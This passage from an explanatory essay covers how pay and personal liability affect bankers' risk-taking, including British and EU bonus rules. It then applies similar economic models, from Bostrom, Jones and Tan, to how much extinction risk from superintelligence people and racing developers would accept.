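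Limited liability put shareholders in much the same position as the managers. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied nearly a hundred large American banks. At the end of 2006, shareholders' own money funded an average of only 6.7% of these banks' assets. Lenders bear any loss beyond that, so they normally charge a risky bank more interest. But the government insured ordinary depositors, and lenders to the largest banks could expect a rescue, so a bank could take more risk without paying much more to borrow.

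### How long a bonus would have to wait

Suppose a bank can follow a risky strategy that earns 1 a year, with a 10% chance each year of ruining the bank, or a safe strategy that earns 0.5. The manager gets 20% of the profit at the end of each year the bank survives. On average, the risky strategy pays him 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 a year and the safe one pays him 0.10. If ruin would cost everyone involved 20 in total, the risky strategy loses them 1.1 a year on average, but the manager still prefers it.

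Now suppose the bank pays the bonus only if it survives for five years. The risky loans stay on its books, so it faces the same 10% chance of failing each year and has a 59% chance of surviving all five.

| Years the bank must survive before it pays | Expected bonus, risky strategy | Expected bonus, safe strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.131 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.118 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.096 | 0.10 |
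| 10 | 0.070 | 0.10 |

The manager switches to the safe strategy once his bonus is deferred for seven years, however patient he is. An impatient manager values any delayed bonus less, but he would wait equally long for the bonus from either strategy, so his discount rate doesn't affect which one he prefers. Deferral works here by making his pay depend on the bank's survival, so it would work even on a manager who cared nothing for the bank's future.

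The required wait grows quickly as ruin becomes less likely. If the yearly chance of ruin is 1%, the manager prefers the safe strategy only if the bank has to survive a wait of at least 69 years, which is longer than almost any career. Yet if ruin would cost 100, the risky strategy would earn nothing on average for everyone together, compared with 0.5 from the safe strategy.

The example leaves out the rest of the manager's career. Suppose he gets a bonus every December, ruin would end his working life, and he can change strategy each year, risking ruin only in the years when he chooses the risky one. That strategy raises the year's expected bonus by 0.08 but carries a 10% chance of losing all his later pay, so he chooses it only when he expects that later pay to be less than 0.8. Working backwards from retirement shows that he chooses the safe strategy until he has six years left, then the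 risky one every year. Short tenure therefore makes him take more risk, but only because ruin would end his career. If another bank would hire him on the same terms the day after the collapse, he would have no later pay to lose and would choose the risky strategy throughout his career.

A manager could also offset the effect of deferred pay by hedging, for example by buying a contract that pays out if his bank's shares collapse. And most bankers don't choose the whole bank's strategy. One trader's losses seldom ruin a bank, so a reckless trader usually keeps his deferred bonus, while a careful one can lose hers because of her colleagues' losses.

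### Did pay cause the crisis?

Bear Stearns, a Wall Street investment bank, sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency deal in March 2008. Its larger rival Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, lost $931 million from the peak value of his shares, and his counterpart at Bear Stearns, James Cayne, lost over $900 million. Many commentators concluded that the two men must have misjudged the risks, reasoning that nobody would knowingly gamble away a fortune that large.

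In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up the money, excluding salaries, that the top five executives at each bank had already taken out. The figures are in millions of 2009 dollars.

| 2000–2008, top five executives | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
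| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of their holdings at the start | 798 | 601 |
| Gain over the period | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who kept their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money. Neither bank reclaimed any of the bonuses, although most of the record profits that had justified them disappeared.

Both banks already made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay. This had little effect on long-serving executives, because each year they became free to sell another year's shares. Each bank's executives sold more shares before 2008 than they still held at the end. Executives who sell every year have a reason to keep this year's share price high, even if that means taking a risk that might ruin the bank at some unknown later date.

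These totals don't show that the executives gained from taking the risks, because nobody can observe what they would have earned by running safer banks. Cayne, for example, came out only about $28 million ahead of the $360 million stake he started with. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives didn't foresee the collapse and would have made much more if the banks had survived. They argue that the losses in 2008 don't rule out the possibility that executives acted on bad incentives, though they say the existence of those incentives doesn't prove that anyone did.

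Fahlenbrach and Stulz instead compared banks with each other. They measured how much each chief executive would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1%, and found that banks whose chiefs had more at stake did worse in the crisis. A stake larger by one standard deviation, a typical gap between banks, was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower. After allowing for other differences between banks, they found that those that paid their chiefs larger cash bonuses relative to salary did no worse.

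The chief executives also lost heavily. Fahlenbrach and Stulz put the average loss on shares the chief executives held at the end of 2006 at $31.5 million and the median at $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no share sales in 2007 or 2008. American executives had been required since 1996 to report hedges against losses on their own shares, and a search of the records found none by these chief executives.

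The larger stakes may have been a result of risky lending rather than its cause, since that lending could already have pushed up the price of the chiefs' shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no reliable link between share returns and the percentage of the bank that a chief owned. The study is therefore good evidence that owning shares didn't make chiefs careful, but much weaker evidence that it made them reckless.

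Fahlenbrach and Stulz also give a reason why short tenure might not matter much in a company. If investors foresee a loss ten years away, the share price falls now, so a chief executive who retires next year still loses money on his shares. But this works only if investors understand the risks. The share prices of Bear Stearns and Lehman roughly quadrupled between 2000 and the start of 2007, so investors evidently didn't. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that in such a market, chief executives might have chased short-term profit because they feared losing their jobs if their banks didn't grow.

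### Why both findings can be true

The two studies cover different periods. Bebchuk and colleagues counted the money executives took out over nine years, while Fahlenbrach and Stulz counted what chief executives lost on the shares they still held when the crisis began. An executive can sell hundreds of millions of dollars of shares in the boom and then lose hundreds of millions in the crash, as Fuld did.

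They also disagree less about motives than it seems. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) describe the charge that bankers' pay led to excessive risks, which benefited executives "at the expense of the long-term shareholders". Fahlenbrach and Stulz found little sign of that. But shareholders can gain from a risk that is bad for lenders and the public. Suppose ruin costs 20 in the earlier example and shareholders lose only 2 of it. After paying the manager, they expect 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52 a year from the risky strategy and 0.40 from the safe one. A manager whose pay perfectly matched the shareholders' interests would therefore also choose the risky strategy, and lenders and the public would bear the other 18 if ruin occurred.

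Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite earlier research that fits this explanation. After the deregulation of American banking, the link between chief executives' pay and bank performance strengthened most at the most thinly capitalized banks, whose shareholders had the least to lose if the bank failed.

Some managers misjudged the risk, and better-timed bonuses would not have stopped them. A manager who thinks the yearly chance of ruin is 1%, when it is 10%, will prefer the risky strategy even if he has to wait ten years for his bonus. Pay could still have made the mistake more likely, since someone who earns a fortune from a type of loan has little reason to look hard for its flaws. German leaders in 1917 may have believed the navy's forecast for a similar reason, though this is equally hard to prove in both cases.

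Neither study covers the lower-ranking traders and mortgage staff, who might earn a large yearly bonus but own few shares. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, said in 2009 that badly designed pay could lead such employees, as well as senior executives, to take imprudent risks.

### Bankers whose families could lose their savings

Researchers can't rerun 2008 with different pay rules, but they can compare bankers in nineteenth-century New England, where changes to marriage law left some with more to lose than others for reasons unrelated to banking. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses this difference to test whether personal liability makes bankers more careful.

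Bank presidents at the time owned large parts of their banks, and the shares carried double liability. If a bank failed and couldn't repay its creditors, a federal official could collect more money from each shareholder, up to the amount paid in for the shares. Suppose a president's shares had cost $10,000 and his household had $12,000 in other savings, of which $8,000 had come from his wife. Under common law, a wife's property passed to her husband on marriage, so the official could collect the full $10,000. From the 1840s, New England states began to let newly married women keep their own property. If the president had married after the change, the official could collect only the $4,000 that was his own.

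Koudijs and colleagues controlled for each president's age, his age at first marriage and where he lived, because a simple comparison of the two groups would mostly have been between older and younger bankers. They could still compare presidents with different liability because states changed the law at different times and some widowers remarried after the change.

Banks whose presidents had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The Cato Institute's *For Richer, for Poorer*, a summary by the same researchers, adds that the effect was stronger for presidents with richer wives, as one would expect if the threat to the family's money was what mattered.

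Caution can also do harm if bankers refuse good loans as well as bad ones. The researchers looked for this harm among about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census, using steam power as an example of an expensive new technology. Firms were more likely to use steam in counties with more bank capital, but it made no difference whether the bank presidents there had married before or after the change in the law.

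This study separates the effect of liability from that of time horizon, two explanations that usually occur together. The new laws reduced how much of a loss bankers bore, but didn't shorten their tenure or their lives or make them less patient, and bankers still took more risk. Depositors had no government insurance and therefore strong reason to watch their banks closely, but their monitoring didn't make up for the reduced liability.

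It is less clear how well personal liability would work in a giant modern bank. Fuld's shares at their peak were worth well under 1% of what Lehman owed when it failed, so no banker could pay for such a collapse. But liability can deter people without covering the damage. In the earlier example, with yearly bonuses, a personal loss of 0.8 would deter the manager from the risky strategy, and that is four of his bonuses and only 4% of the total damage. If the yearly chance of ruin were 1%, the loss would have to be 9.8, or 49 bonuses, which few people could pay. Like deferral, personal liability is much better at discouraging likely disasters than rare ones.

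### Deferral and clawback in Britain and the EU

After the crisis, governments agreed that bankers should wait for part of their bonuses. European Union rules made banks defer at least 40% of bonuses for staff who could put the bank at risk, and at least 60% of the largest bonuses, originally for at least three years. Britain went further and made the highest-paid senior managers wait seven years, starting with bonuses for 2016. British rules also introduced clawback, which lets a bank take back a bonus it has already paid if serious misconduct or a failure of risk management comes to light within seven years of the award.

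In October 2025 Britain cut the minimum wait for deferred bonuses to four years. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out the new rules in its policy statement *PS21/25* (2025). A bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. It can start paying the deferred part after one year, whereas some senior managers previously had to wait three.

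Under the old rules, a bank that awarded one of those senior managers a £1 million bonus and paid it as quickly as allowed would hold back £600,000 at first and still hold £480,000 after three years. Under the new rules, it would hold back £468,000 at first and only £117,000 after three years.

Neither version of the rules would change the manager's choice in the earlier example. If the bank awards his bonus at the end of the first year, the risky strategy is worth about 0.136 to him under the old rules and about 0.161 under the new ones. Both values exceed the 0.10 from the safe strategy, mostly because he gets so much of the money at once. Clawback could change his choice, because the risky strategy would be worth only 0.086 if the bank could recover the whole bonus whenever it failed within seven years of the award. In practice, a bank can cancel a future payment much more easily than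 it can recover a past one, because the manager may have spent the money and may contest the claim in court.

The PRA defended a four-year deferral period with its own analysis of how long bad outcomes take to surface. In recent years, 70% had come to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. This is a sensible basis for choosing a deferral period and a good argument against the three years that some firms wanted. But 30% surfaced later, and the true share may be higher because the figures can't include problems that nobody has found yet. Recent years also included nothing like 2008, when risks that had built up over a long boom went wrong together.

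The regulators also wanted to help British banks compete for staff, and most other countries had shorter waits. A country that is stricter than its rivals may lose bankers to them, so each country has a reason to relax its rules even if all would be safer with strict ones. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) quotes the head of the PRA, Sam Woods, promising not to encourage "the reckless pay structures that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis", so he evidently regards the dispute over pay's role in the crisis as settled.

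Banks could also apply the shorter wait to bonuses they had already awarded but not yet paid. By then, only the bonuses for 2016 and 2017 had gone through the full seven years. Even if a bank or a regulator links a manager's pay to long-term results, a later regulator can reverse that decision, much as a later president can cancel a flood programme.

### The shift to fixed pay

From 2014 the EU also capped bonuses at the size of a banker's fixed pay, or twice that with shareholders' approval. In *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation* (2018), Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner found that banks made up for the smaller bonuses with higher fixed pay. They found no fall in banks' risk-taking, though they called that evidence only suggestive. Britain removed its cap in 2023, after leaving the EU, and the Bank of England expects the shorter deferral of bonuses to help reverse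 the shift towards fixed pay.

The regulators dislike high fixed pay because a bank can't cut it when a manager is found to have been at fault, or when profits fall. But fixed pay also gives managers less reason to gamble. A manager on a salary of 0.10 gets nothing extra from the risky strategy and loses the salary if the bank fails, so he prefers the safe one. If the cap moved pay toward fixed salaries without reducing risk, managers' bonuses were probably not the main cause of the risk. Shareholders, who choose the managers, still stood to gain from it.

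### Making named managers answer for failures

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in 2016, is meant to give managers more to lose personally. After 2008, regulators had found it hard to punish anyone because decisions had passed through so many committees. Banks now have to state in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If something goes wrong in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it, even after the manager has left the job. An early plan would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped it before the regime started, so regulators have to prove that the manager did not.

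A related law made it a crime for a senior manager to take a decision that causes a bank to fail, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors have to show that the manager knew of the danger and behaved far worse than anyone could reasonably expect. The law therefore doesn't cover managers who failed to see the risk. Based on Fahlenbrach and Stulz's evidence, such managers may have been the majority in 2008.

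The regime's effect on risk is hard to separate from the effects of other changes after the crisis, including much higher capital requirements. The *Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes* (2026) repeats a common view that the regime has raised standards of governance and conduct, along with firms' complaints about its cost. Better conduct does not necessarily lower the chance of ruin, and British banks have not faced another crisis on the scale of 2008 since the regime began.

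The changes regulators made in April 2026 were mostly administrative. For example, a bank that needs a temporary senior manager used to have 12 weeks to get the regulator's approval. The bank now has 12 weeks to apply, and the temporary manager can stay in the role until the regulator decides (HFW, 2026). The conduct rules for senior managers apply to that person in the meantime. Larger changes need an act of Parliament, which the government has promised when there is time for it.

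## How much AI risk would people alive today accept?

Some researchers expect that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking, could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, though it might also kill everyone. If both outcomes are possible, everyone alive today could lose their remaining years or gain centuries of life. The amount of risk they would accept could then depend on how many years they have left.

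In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day. Bostrom spent much of his career warning about human extinction and its effect on future generations, but here he takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who are already alive.

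### Forty years or 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that risk for life would live about 1,400 more years on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone this lower risk. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever

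x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The limit is high because the possible gain, 1,360 years, is 34 times the possible loss. The limit also depends on a person's age.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk if success gives 1,400 years | Highest risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 67% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 60 | 96% | 25% |

If success brings 1,400 years, old and young people would accept almost the same risk, because whether they have 10 or 60 years left, they would lose little compared with what they could gain. Age matters much more if success adds only 20 years. The size of the gain therefore affects the answer more than the age of the person deciding, and nobody knows how large the gain would be. If Bostrom had assumed a million years, for example because people could keep backup copies of their minds, the highest risk they would accept would have been above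 99.99% for everyone in the table.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. Safety researchers might make a later launch less dangerous, but about one person in 40 would die during each year of waiting. In Bostrom's basic timing model, m₀ is the yearly chance of death now (1/40), m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of extinction. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when that risk has fallen to

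(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already below this level, launching at once is best. The formula gives these results when the risk starts at 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays make sense at intermediate rates of progress. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves so little that an immediate launch is better, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

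Age matters far more in deciding when to launch superintelligence than in choosing between launching now and never. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left should want to wait only about four months and launch at a risk of 48%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Both would still think superintelligence is worth building.

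Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI (AI that roughly matches humans) becomes available, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it in their work. Progress would slow once they had solved the easier problems. Suppose launching AGI immediately carries a 20% risk of extinction, a year of safety work cuts this to 6%, and each later year removes only a twentieth of the remaining risk. Launching immediately gives the average person an 80% chance of reaching the longer life. Waiting a year raises that to 92%, even after allowing for the 2.5% chance of dying in the meantime, but waiting a second year lowers it to 90%.

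The best pause in this example is therefore about a year. In Bostrom's more detailed versions, it is often a few months or a few years. In some of them, it is better to reach AGI sooner so that the productive period starts earlier. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers reach AGI quickly and then pause.

Pausing has option value if tests can show how dangerous the system is. The best plan is then to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones, rather than fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom warns that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work to less careful countries or turning into a permanent ban.

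### Why impatience makes people more careful

A short time horizon can come from having few years left to live, which raises the risk a person would accept in this model, or from a high discount rate, which lowers it. Someone with few years left has little to lose from a failed launch. An impatient person of any age gives almost full weight to losing the next few years and little weight to the centuries that success would bring.

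In Bostrom's formula, a discount rate is added to m₀ + r in the denominator and doesn't change the numerator, so it lowers the risk at which it is best to launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. The same rate has a larger effect when the only choice is between launching now and never launching, lowering the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%. At 33% a year, the average discount rate that experiments have found in adults, the highest acceptable risk is below 10%.

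A surprise attack or a risky loan usually brings its benefits first and its harm later, which makes it attractive to an impatient leader. With superintelligence, extinction would come immediately, while most of the benefit would be spread over the following centuries. Impatience should therefore make people more cautious about AI, as long as the main benefit is longer life.

Discounting can shorten the best delay instead of lengthening it if life after the launch is also better, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for it. The turning point depends on how fast safety improves. In Bostrom's equations, it is about 1.2 times today's quality of life if the risk falls by 10% a year, and about 3.4 times if it falls by 1%. If life afterwards would be twice as good and the risk falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate shortens the best delay from 9.2 years to 6.7. If the only choice is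 between launching now and never launching, discounting lowers the acceptable risk however good life would become.

Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom takes a typical degree of this risk aversion from health economics, under which someone would want at least a 60% chance of doubling their years before accepting the gamble. This lowers the limit only from 97% to 93% when the choice is between 40 and 1,400 years. With a 3% discount rate, it lowers the limit from 44% to 35%. The discount rate therefore matters much more than this amount of risk aversion.

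### Old and sick people, and old leaders

Bostrom concludes that old, sick, poor or miserable people have less to lose than young and comfortable people, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. The old and sick also may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one. He adds that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch earlier than one that weighs everyone equally.

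Some people think that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and that further years are worth much less. On this view, society should give more weight to the young and wait longer to build superintelligence. Bostrom replies that extra years may seem unattractive now because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

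Old people may also want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That is plausible for a whole population but less so for an old leader, whose parents have probably died and whose closest relatives may mostly be younger. Concern for family therefore gives an old leader a reason to wait, even though self-interest is a reason to hurry.

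The studies of older leaders and war can't show which reason would matter more. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, talking about organ transplants and living to 150. The conversation shows an interest in long life, but it isn't evidence about their AI policies.

Leaders might also wait too long. Bostrom points out that if the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades, and the launch might never happen. He thinks competition would probably prevent this.

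### Would people take the risk for money?

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction this wealth would justify. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. He made up the 1% for illustration.

American estimates of the value of life imply that a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% yearly chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. If the yearly risk were 2%, it would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and society should stop at once.

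Life becomes more valuable compared with consumption as people get richer, so at some point society should stop using the AI even if the risk is only 1% a year. The timing depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer. The total risk of extinction would be about one in three.

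Now suppose each doubling of consumption adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before. On a scale where death is 0 and average American life today is 6, the first doubling raises wellbeing to 6.5, the second raises it to 6.75, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Society should then stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

On this scale, a gamble between infinite wealth and extinction would be worth taking only if the risk of extinction was below 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. People would also grow richer without AI, at perhaps 2% a year, and accounting for that halves the highest acceptable risk to about 7%.

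In Jones's second model, AI poses a single risk of extinction at launch instead of a risk every year, and it can also lengthen life. The model assumes that people live 100 years on average without AI. The table shows the highest risk of extinction they would accept.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, 200-year lives | Infinite wealth, same lifespan | Infinite wealth, 200-year lives |
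|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (each doubling adds almost the same) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Fast (each doubling adds half as much) | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| Very fast (each doubling adds a quarter as much) | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

Jones finds the first row unappealing, and economists often assume that extra consumption loses value faster than it does in that row. In the other two rows, almost all of the willingness to take risks comes from longer life, because extra years don't lose value in this model the way extra money does. In the second row, doubling lifespans with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26%.

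The result also suggests that rich people should be more cautious than poor people if money is all they can gain. Under the assumption in the second row, an average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% in exchange for 10% growth, while someone who consumes ten times as much should accept only about 0.14%. Heads of government and the owners of AI companies are mostly rich, so longer life, power or fame would explain any large risk they take better than extra consumption would.

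### Paying to make AI safer

People who would accept a large risk might still pay a lot to reduce it, just as a patient who agrees to dangerous surgery may pay for a better surgeon. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much selfish people would spend on safety. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person.

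In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Selfish people would want to spend 15.8% of national income on safety every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. If they also cared about one future generation as large as today's population, they would want to spend 29.5%.

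These figures depend on guesses about how well the spending works, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. For selfish people, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income. It was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The simulations assumed a risk of at most 2%, while AI researchers in a survey he cites gave median estimates of 5% or 10%.

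His main example describes a 40-year-old with 40 years left, who would still have 30 years to lose when the danger arrived. Someone with 15 years left would have only five. Under the same equations, if each year of life is worth the same, this older person should want to spend nothing on safety. This is the clearest case in these models of a short remaining life leading to neglect of a catastrophic risk, and it doesn't depend on any prospect of longer life. But it applies only to someone who doesn't care at all what happens to younger people.

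### Does a 97% limit trade most lives for a few?

Bostrom says in a footnote that the 97% risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die at the launch. One critic asked readers to imagine a superintelligence that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each. In the simple model, this is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet most people would find the certain killing monstrous. The critic argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should still prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have children. On that reasoning, if killing 97% for certain is monstrous, a 97% chance of killing everyone must be even worse.

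Bostrom answered that he had never meant 97% as a limit of acceptability. It is only the level of risk below which a launch would raise life expectancy, and his later models include some of the factors that the simple one omits. He also said that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

The first reply is fair but doesn't remove the problem, because launching at a high risk can also be optimal in the later models. In the timing example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching at the best time still carries a 32% chance of killing everyone. Jones acknowledges a similar weakness in his own models, which treat the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction. He notes that many people would not see the two as equivalent.

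People with even a modest concern for future generations would accept much less risk. In the same example, launching after 8.8 years gives a life expectancy of about 774 years. If people were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk of extinction to 16%. Many parents might think the lower risk worth the lost years.

Bostrom says he would not adopt the person-affecting view on its own, but that it is worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethics. He does not claim that future generations are unimportant. In earlier work, he showed that if future people count as much as people alive today, even a very long delay can be worthwhile to lower the risk of extinction.

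His supporters argue that most people care mainly about themselves and their families, and point to falling birth rates and government debt as signs that societies give little weight to later generations. His critics reply that people who care less about the future than the present can still care a great deal about whether humanity survives, and that governments already plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste.

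Giving more weight to future people can favour either caution or risk-taking. When Jones did so, the risk worth accepting for infinite wealth fell from 7% to 3% if lifespans stayed the same. If lifespans doubled, it rose from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. The increase assumes only AI can lengthen lives. If ordinary medicine would eventually do the same, future generations would gain much less from the gamble. Bostrom accepts that an approaching breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting as long as 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

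### Consent, and what people say they want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence. He doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. A defender of an early launch could reply that people who die during a delay haven't agreed to it either, but a delay, unlike extinction, leaves a later majority free to choose a launch.

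Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the paper's restriction to living people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that politicians or AI executives may still take literally. He also doubts that the models describe what living people want. He expects that an average person, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd.

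No published survey seems to have asked people of different ages how much AI risk they would accept, so the nearest evidence is how worried they are. YouGov found that 60% of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. This fits the idea that people with fewer years left have less to lose, but the same polling found no age difference in concern about nuclear weapons or world war, which would also take more years from the young. It found about as large an age difference for asteroids and alien invasion as for AI. YouGov attributes part of the pattern to different beliefs about extinction.

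Other polling suggests that people aged 18 to 24 are the least likely to agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, although a majority of every age group agrees. Neither result shows whether older people would want an earlier launch, because someone can worry a lot about a risk and still accept it for a large enough reward.

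## AI companies and governments: deciding in a race

Few of the people in those polls will have any say in when to launch a superintelligence. For now, that decision lies with a handful of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) and the governments of the United States and China. Because they are racing each other, even the most patient of them is under pressure to act before its rivals do.

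### What the developers say about the danger

In 2023 the heads of three leading AI developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argued in an essay of 30 November 2026 that the risk has no fixed probability because it depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He thinks the right choices could make it very small.

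WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives his reasons for continuing. He wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. They proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as their safety methods improve. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI says it would rather give up superintelligence than build it and lose human control. But it also wants common standards for the whole industry, so that careful companies don't lose out to careless ones.

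At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, Elon Musk, who runs the company, said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." An offhand remark is weak evidence of his motives. Taken literally, though, it means Musk would gain something from a disaster that most of its victims would not, and only if it happened during his lifetime.

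The reason for going ahead that comes up most often is that rivals will do so anyway. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical review of an essay Amodei published in January 2026, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei rules out doing very much because others will go ahead regardless. If they will, one company's restraint might protect nobody.

### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

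Tan (2026) models this reasoning in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two countries race to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes nearly the whole prize. Deployment by either country might also cause a disaster that would harm both equally.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, the chance of success is 80%, and a disaster would cost each country 1,000. A country that is sure its rival will otherwise deploy an equally dangerous system compares

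deploying first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130

coming second: 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

The country deploys even though it expects to lose 130, because coming second would be worse. The expected loss of 200 from a disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out, leaving an expected prize of 80 against a cost of 10. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the results would be −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying first would still be better by 70.

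Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which countries deploy at an expected loss. In this example, a country would rather deploy first than come second if the prize is above 12.5, but it can expect to gain from deploying only if the prize is above 262.5. The two countries together can expect to gain only if the prize is above 512.5. Making the disaster ten times as bad raises the 262.5 threshold to 2,512.5 but doesn't change the 12.5 threshold, so the suicide region grows.

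Under nuclear deterrence, a country that refrains from a first strike will probably survive, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. But in Tan's race, waiting gives a country no protection from its rival's mistakes.

Tan points out that his result doesn't depend on how patient the players are. Giving more weight to the future makes the disaster look worse, but equally so in both lines, so two leaders who cared as much about the next thousand years as about tomorrow could still race into the disaster.

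### When the loss does not cancel

The calculation assumes that the rival will certainly deploy. If both countries wait, neither wins the prize or suffers the disaster, so each gets zero, which is much better than −130. So a country that trusts its rival to wait should wait too.

Suppose a country thinks its rival will deploy with probability q if the country holds back. The country then loses an average of 200q by waiting and 130 by deploying, so it should deploy only if q is above 65%. If the disaster were ten times as bad, q would have to be above 96.5%. A larger disaster therefore does deter the country from deploying, unless it thinks its rival is almost certain to deploy.

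Tan defends his assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to keep accelerating. That may be right, but countries can misjudge their rivals, as the Americans did when they raced Germany to build an atomic bomb. Anyone who wants to go ahead also has a reason to exaggerate how determined the rival is.

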